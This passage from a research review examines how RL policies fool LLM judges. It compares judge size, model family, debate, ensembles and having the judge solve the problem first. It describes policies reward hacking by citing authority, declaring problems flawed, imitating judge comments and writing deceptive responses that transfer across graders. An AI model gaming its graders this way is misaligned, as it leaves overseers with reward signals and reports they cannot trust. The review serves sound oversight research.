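In 11 of the 12 pairs, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The exception was Qwen3 0.6B, which had 39% as many parameters as the 1.5B policy it graded. The policy fooled it about as fast and as thoroughly as it fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge, which had a similar AUC. This is weak evidence against the idea that the gap decides how a judge is fooled. The small judge solved 58.5% of the problems, nearly as many as the policy, so there was little gap in ability. The policy also fooled the larger judge so thoroughly that a worse result for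 the small one would have been hard to see.

### Family and ability

Wang's judges came from several model families. Against the 0.5B policy, the final $h$ at 7B to 8B parameters was 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo 2, so the judge from the policy's own family held up best. If a shared family makes a judge easier to fool, the effect was too small to outweigh the Qwen judge's other strengths. It also had the highest AUC of the three, followed by Llama and then OLMo 2.

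Comparing judges of similar AUC gives the opposite impression, that unrelated judges are harder to fool. Against the 0.5B policy, the 3B Llama judge started with an AUC of 0.762 and ended with an $h$ of 0.83, while the 1.5B Qwen judge started at 0.740 and ended at 0.98. The Llama judge also had the lower final $h$ against the 1.5B policy. The 8B Llama and 3B Qwen judges had almost identical AUCs, but their final $h$ was 0.67 and 0.82 respectively.

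Being unrelated to the policy can't be the whole explanation, because the 1B OLMo judge had nearly the same AUC as the 3B Llama judge and the policy fooled it almost completely. Size may also matter. In each of these comparisons, the Llama judge had at least twice as many parameters as the Qwen judge it beat, and when Llama and Qwen judges were both 3B, the 0.5B policy fooled them equally. These results could therefore support choosing a judge from the policy's family, avoiding that family, or ignoring family and choosing the largest judge, though within every family the larger judge was less fooled.

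Policies also adapted their style to the judge's family. They had learned to put the final answer after a row of number signs, but under the 3B Llama judge, several runs largely switched to "The answer is", a common phrase in Llama's own output. In one run, wrong answers in the new style fooled the judge more often than wrong answers in the old one.

A judge smaller than the policy and from the same family would help separate the effect of size from that of family. Wang tried Qwen2.5 0.5B, but its AUC was 0.581, below the preset minimum of 0.60. Wang also recommends testing both policies with every judge, including at least three sizes in two or more new families, and adding a second task.

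### When the policy overtakes the judge

Kenton and colleagues studied the case that Wang's experiment mostly leaves out. Their policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used competition mathematics problems, about 66% of which the judge could solve itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

To follow the judge's reliability, they compared its verdicts with the true answers using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

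$$\text{MCC}=\frac{AD-BC}{\sqrt{(A+B)(C+D)(A+C)(B+D)}}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepted and rejected, and $C$ and $D$ are the corresponding numbers for wrong answers. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.52. If it later accepts 68 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.15. The share of right verdicts falls much less, from 80% to 71%, because a judge that accepts nearly everything is usually right when most answers are correct.

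In the experiment, the policy's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, whereas training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The policy had learned to cite authority, declare problems flawed and insert comments that imitated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its responses imitated the judge in this way.

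The frozen judge's reliability fell as the policy overtook it, but the policy was also getting more practice at exploiting that judge, so this result doesn't prove the gap account. In Wang's runs, judges became less reliable even though the policies' accuracy stayed flat or fell, so a frozen judge can fail without the policy overtaking it.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, and the policy exploited it faster. The judge's weights, size, tokenizer and family were unchanged, so the experiment separates the effect of ability from the effects of the other mismatches. But the policy was also unchanged, so weakening the judge widened the gap between them. Both accounts therefore predict faster exploitation, and the experiment can't distinguish them.

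Extra help can partly make up for a weak judge. The main method in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is debate, in which the policy also plays a critic that attacks each solution before the judge decides. With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the policy's peak accuracy rose to 74.7%. With the weakened judge, adding a round in which the policy answers the critic brought accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a critic alone. Critics need a word limit, because without one they learned to win by overwhelming the judge with text. The paper proposes that debate should work when the critic classifies answers more accurately than the judge does alone. If so, the policy's lead over the judge can become useful, since a stronger policy also makes a stronger critic.

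### Ability that the judge doesn't use

A judge that can solve a problem can still accept a wrong answer to it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts, so policy and judge began with the same weights. The original judge's false-positive rate on the policy's wrong answers rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4B model, from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8B model and from 0.60 to 0.89 for the 14B model, so the larger models were no better protected.

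In another sense, the judge was far ahead of the policy. Zhou had kept the policy from reasoning at length, so the same 4B model solved only about 20% of the GSM8K problems as the policy but 93% when it worked them out as the judge. The judge still accepted wrong answers despite its ability and its lead over the policy, because it was rating how convincing they looked.

Telling the judge to recompute the answer hardly helped, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, with the policy's solution still in view, the rate fell to 1.2%. The policy, the judge's weights and the gap between judge and policy were the same in both cases. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. When this version provided the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

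There is a simple reason why this works. If the judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate on those problems can't be higher than its own error rate:

$$\text{FPR}\le 1-\text{(the judge's solving accuracy)}$$

For a judge that solves 93% of the problems, the limit is 7%. The method needs a capable judge and answers that can be matched exactly. On programming problems where judges selected among 16 solutions, Zhou measured how far the judge's approval exceeded the share that passed the tests. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the excess from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B judge but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7B judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

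The policy's accuracy sets a different limit. If the policy is correct with probability $a$ and the judge rejects a share $m$ of its correct answers, the judge's approval rate exceeds the true accuracy by

$$(1-a)\,\text{FPR}-a\,m\;\le\;1-a$$

The 4B policy came close to this limit. Its approval rate was 94% and its accuracy was 20%, so the excess was 0.74 out of a possible 0.80. When Zhou let the policy reason before answering, its accuracy started at 84% and the excess was only 0.09. So on a fixed task, a more capable policy leaves less room for false approval, which is the opposite of what the gap account would suggest. There is more room again when developers move on to harder problems, as they usually do when a policy improves.

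A judge's measured accuracy can mislead if the test answers differ from the ones that later fool it. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict exploitation from each judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, and the prediction had an AUC of 0.379, worse than guessing, because those answers didn't include the degenerate responses their policies used to exploit the judges. Wang's AUC was a better guide, probably because it came from the policy's own complete solutions, the same kind of answers that later fooled the judges.

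## Whether graders from another model family catch errors the policy's own family misses

A judge that works out its own answer can approve a wrong one only by making the same mistake as the policy. A copy of the policy is especially likely to do that, because it learned the same false facts and bad habits. This is the main argument for deliberately choosing a grader from another family. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, its false-positive rate is

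$$\text{FPR}=e\times s$$

where $e$ is how often the judge is wrong on the questions the policy gets wrong, and $s$ is how often their wrong answers are then identical. If the judge fails on half of those questions and repeats the policy's answer 60% of the time, it accepts 30% of the policy's wrong answers. If it repeats the answer only a third of the time, it accepts 17%. A judge from another family might lower $e$ by knowing things the policy doesn't, or lower $s$ by making different mistakes.

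Most judges rate the policy's solution without first solving the problem, so the formula doesn't apply exactly. A judge may still be less likely to reject a bad step that it would have taken itself.

### Thirty-seven models checking one another

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this on 37 models with 0.5B to 72B parameters. The models solved problems from nine benchmarks covering math, logic puzzles, common sense and factual knowledge. They then labeled their own and each other's answers correct or incorrect without a reference answer. Most comparisons use the 21 post-trained models, which belong to four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

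The study's main measure is *verifier gain*. Suppose a policy keeps generating solutions until the judge accepts one. The accepted solution is correct with a probability equal to the judge's precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The gain is this precision minus the policy's accuracy $a$:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{a\,\text{TPR}}{a\,\text{TPR}+(1-a)\,\text{FPR}}-a$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. If a policy gets 60 of 100 solutions right, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3 accepts 54 correct solutions and 12 wrong ones. Its precision is 0.82, a gain of 0.22 over the policy's accuracy of 0.60. With a false-positive rate of 0.5, the judge accepts 20 wrong solutions, and the gain falls to 0.13.

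The formula pools all problems, which can overstate the benefit. If a policy always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, resampling can't help, yet the formula predicts a gain of 0.25 for the first judge. Lu and colleagues therefore ran the resampling for 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher predicted gain improved more, so the measure is at least useful for comparing judges.

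Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of other families. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own. Models that solved problems better were also more accurate judges overall, but they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, and slightly fewer from other families.

One reason may be that the strongest models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If an error remains in a Qwen3 solution, the model has already missed it once, so a second check by the same model is unlikely to find it.

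Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using a separate model that turns text into vectors. Both within and between families, a judge was more likely to accept a wrong solution the more that solution resembled the judge's own. Between families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. The trends were in the same direction when the researchers measured similarity by the probability that the judge assigned to the solver's text.

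Some of the cross-family advantage may come from differences in the solvers' ability. The solvers in a Qwen3 judge's own family are mostly strong, while the other families include weaker ones with more room to improve. With a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, the gain is 0.22 for a policy that is right 60% of the time but only 0.06 for one that is right 90% of the time. The higher false-positive rates within families don't depend on this room, but they could partly reflect the subtler mistakes of stronger solvers.

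Some of the study's "cross-family" pairs are also closely related. The DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on its own model's outputs, and the researchers counted each family's base models as a separate family. The average may therefore understate the benefit of an unrelated judge. Three of the four post-trained families have nearly the same tokenizer, so the results provide little evidence about tokenizer mismatch.

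Post-training for reasoning widened the difference between checking answers from a model's own family and checking those from other families. It improved Qwen2.5's problem-solving accuracy by 8.2% and Qwen3's by 35.4%. The post-trained models gained less from checking their own answers than their base versions did, and accepted more of their own wrong answers. Their gains from checking other families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

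Gains were also larger for math, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions about facts. A judge can check a Sudoku grid much more easily than it can solve one, but to check a fact it needs the same knowledge as the policy.

All these gains come from selecting responses, not from training against the judge. A grader that selects well can still give poor results when used for training, as the Llama-based reward models did with the Tülu policy.

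### The same wrong answers from different companies

The case for a grader from another family is weaker if all families make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, which is the $s$ in the formula above. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Questions with one especially tempting wrong option probably account for part of the excess.

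The researchers then estimated what makes two models err alike. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement, a shared architecture added 7.6, and having both models one standard deviation more accurate than average added 5.0. On the Stanford data, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while the same increase in accuracy added 13.5. Two accurate models from different companies can therefore share more mistakes than two average models from the same company.

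Models with unrelated names can also closely resemble each other. Google's text-unicorn chose the same wrong option as Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure compares their observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

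$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If two models agree 70% of the time and unrelated ones would agree 55% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.33. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their top choices. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and $\kappa$ rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise. A preliminary analysis of Mamba, which processes text without the attention mechanism of ordinary language models, also suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to make a model's mistakes different.

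A stronger judge can still grade better despite this trend. If $e$ falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while $s$ rises from 0.60 to 0.75, the false-positive rate falls from 0.30 to 0.23. But the trend reduces the extra benefit of choosing a judge from a different family. Both studies date from early or mid-2025 and use multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how similar today's models' mistakes are in longer answers.

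A judge's mistakes do more damage in training when the policy shares them. Suppose a policy answers a question four times, giving the same wrong answer three times and the right answer once. A judge that makes the same mistake and accepts only matching answers gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO then assigns +0.25 to each wrong answer and −0.75 to the right one, which trains the policy to repeat the mistake. A judge with a different wrong answer rejects all four, so the policy learns nothing from that question. This follows from the arithmetic, but no one has tested how often it happens in real training.

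### Judges that favor similar models

Shared mistakes also distort comparisons between models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each model used as a judge in this way overrated weaker models, particularly those from its own company, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It also marked right answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong, which led it to underrate stronger models.

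Goel and colleagues also tested nine judges in a more usual role, grading free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions without a reference answer. Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 51%, so the judge had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

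All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. The adjusted correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was lower for large judges than for small ones. It fell from 0.60 to 0.42 between the 7B and 72B Qwen2.5 judges, and from 0.65 to 0.45 between the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 judges. These correlations suggest that avoiding models with the judge's own name is not enough to remove the bias, though no one has made a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability.

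This bias may matter less for training than for leaderboards, because GRPO cancels any bonus that all of the policy's responses share.

A model's check on its own work can still be informative. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had small models answer multiple-choice questions and then say whether their answers were correct. On difficult school science questions, Qwen2.5 7B's verdicts separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for the average log-probability it had assigned to its answer tokens. On questions about common misconceptions, the AUC for its verdicts was only 0.67, and an 8B DeepSeek model's verdicts scored 0.49, about the same as guessing.

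One would expect this if a model can catch its own slips but not its own false beliefs. However, Phalod cautions that the two sets of questions don't separate kinds of error cleanly, and a simpler log-probability measure often did as well as self-checking.

### Whether answers that fool one judge fool others

A second judge from another family is useful only if it rejects wrong answers that the first one accepts. Wang scored wrong answers that Qwen2.5 judges had accepted during training with a 3B Llama judge that was not used in that training. Here the fooled fraction $h$ compares how often the Llama judge accepts these answers with how often it accepts wrong answers the policy gave before training.

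Answers that fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly transferred, with $h$ at 0.05 for the smaller policy and −0.18 for the larger one. Answers that fooled the 3B and 7B judges transferred in part, with $h$ from 0.07 to 0.36. The 7B figures are slightly unreliable because the grading program marked some correct answers as wrong.

An $h$ near zero doesn't mean that the Llama judge was safe. Before training, it accepted 45% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 54% of the larger one's, so it presumably still accepted close to half of the answers that the 1.5B judge had wrongly accepted.

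It is unclear why answers that fooled stronger judges transferred better. Wang's error counts don't support the explanation that weak judges accept cruder errors that any other judge would catch. In samples of 40 fooling answers, the first error was an arithmetic slip in 10 under the 1.5B judge, 12 under the 3B judge and 9 under the 7B judge.

Zhou found stronger transfer after a Qwen3 4B model had trained on its own verdicts. The table shows the share of the policy's wrong answers that each judge accepted before and after one round of training. The last column converts the change to Wang's measure.

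| Judge | Before | After | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 0.17 |

The Llama judge resisted best, but Gemma did worse than two of the Qwen judges, so being from a different family wasn't enough to protect Gemma. The table also comes from the mildest of three runs. A panel of the Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma judges, which accepts an answer only if all three judges do, accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average across the three runs. The panel can't accept more answers than any of its members, so the Llama judge accepted at least 65% on average, which makes its $h$ about 0.33 or more.

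Answers that fooled one judge also transferred in the other direction, from Gemma to Qwen. A Gemma 3 12B policy trained on its own verdicts learned to reward hack in three of five runs. A Qwen3 4B judge rescored two of those three runs and one run without reward hacking. Its false-positive rate rose from 35% to more than 60% in the two runs with reward hacking and didn't rise in the other.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 8B policy against a Qwen3 4B judge. The policy learned to write responses that deceived the judge instead of helping the user. These responses also scored highly with two much larger judges from OpenAI, GPT-4.1 and the open model gpt-oss-120b.

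The cause may be the Qwen judge's training, in which it learned to grade by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen judges only on gpt-oss-120b's scores, policies still fooled those judges but no longer scored well with gpt-oss-120b. Two models from different families can therefore share weaknesses because one learned from the other's outputs. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also come from the same developer, so the experiment doesn't show how an unrelated judge would have scored the responses.

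### Combining graders with different pretraining

Developers can combine several graders in the hope that their errors cancel. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different the graders need to be. In some ensembles, the reward models differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. In others, they were built on language models pretrained separately with different seeds. Both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models, and separate pretraining helped more.

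Changing the pretraining seed isolates the effect of separate pretraining better than comparing Qwen with Llama, because the architecture, tokenizer and data can stay the same. A related abstract, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, describes how the benefit arises. Reward models that score familiar responses alike can disagree strongly on a trained policy's responses, and best-of-*n* selection favors the responses on which they disagree. A response that wins because one reward model overrates it loses part of its lead when others score it too.

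However, the ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. The policy still learned behaviors that every member scored too high, and averaging doesn't remove an error that all the members share.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how quickly shared errors use up the benefit. If $J$ graders have errors of equal size with an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean score is as reliable as that of

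$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. With a correlation of one third, three graders are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of graders is worth more than three. In Zhou's experiment, the three judges' verdicts on wrong answers had correlations of 0.29 to 0.38. Those are correlations between yes-or-no verdicts, so they give only a rough idea of $\rho$.

The same paper shows how searching harder offsets the benefit of more graders. If developers choose the highest-scoring of $K$ responses, the ensemble's average overestimate of the winner is at most

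$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

plus any constant error on that prompt. Here $v$ measures the spread of the errors that remain after averaging. Doubling the effective number of graders halves $v$, but going from 16 to 256 responses doubles $\log K$ and returns the limit to where it was.

Disagreement between graders can reveal errors they don't share, but not errors they all make. If every grader overrates a response by one point, the scores match what accurate graders would give a response one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can tell these cases apart. Adding more graders with the same bias doesn't help. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), as such an ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the one that is best under the biased average.

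*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 4B policy against graders from several families at once, using frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models alongside the policy itself. The reward was the average log-probability that the four models assigned to "Yes" when asked about a solution. It was smoother than with a single grader, and accuracy on grade-school math rose at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. But the policy was one of its own graders, so part of the reward came from a model that was changing during training.

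Zhou trained a Qwen policy against the three-judge panel that had to be unanimous. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while the policy's accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by a Qwen3 14B judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%. The policy had therefore learned to write errors that also fooled judges outside the panel.

The panel failed because its judges' errors overlapped and because, after self-training, each judge accepted too many wrong answers. Before self-training, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers. Given the judges' individual false-positive rates, it would have accepted 24% if their errors had been independent, so overlap was a large part of the problem. After self-training, in the run shown in the table, the panel accepted 55% and would have accepted 47% with independent errors, so it would have been unreliable even then.

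Replacing the policy's own verdicts with those of a single Llama judge gave a less clear result. After training, the Llama judge's approval rate was 40 percentage points higher than the policy's accuracy. Zhou counts this as a failure, but the gap was already about 33 points before training, as calculated from the judge's verdicts on the full test set. With the policy as its own judge, the gap grew from 51 to 74 points. Training may therefore have widened the gap less with the unrelated judge, although the 40-point figure comes from a smaller set of questions and varied between runs. Wang's runs, with judges from three families, also didn't show clearly whether family matters.

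In these experiments, how the judge checked an answer mattered more than which family the judge came from. The Qwen3 4B judge accepted over 60% of the Gemma policy's wrong answers, but accepted 1% or less of the same answers when it first solved the problem without seeing them. An 8B Llama judge accepted 3.5% of the Qwen policy's wrong answers after committing to its own answer.

Even a judge with the policy's own weights did well this way. In the formula, the Qwen3 4B judge's false-positive rate of 1.2% corresponds to an $e$ of about 0.07 and an $s$ of about 0.17, so the judge and policy rarely made the same mistake. Unlike the policy, the judge had reasoned at length, and a math problem has many possible wrong answers. On questions where both models have learned the same falsehood, longer reasoning would probably help much less, and a judge from another family would help more.
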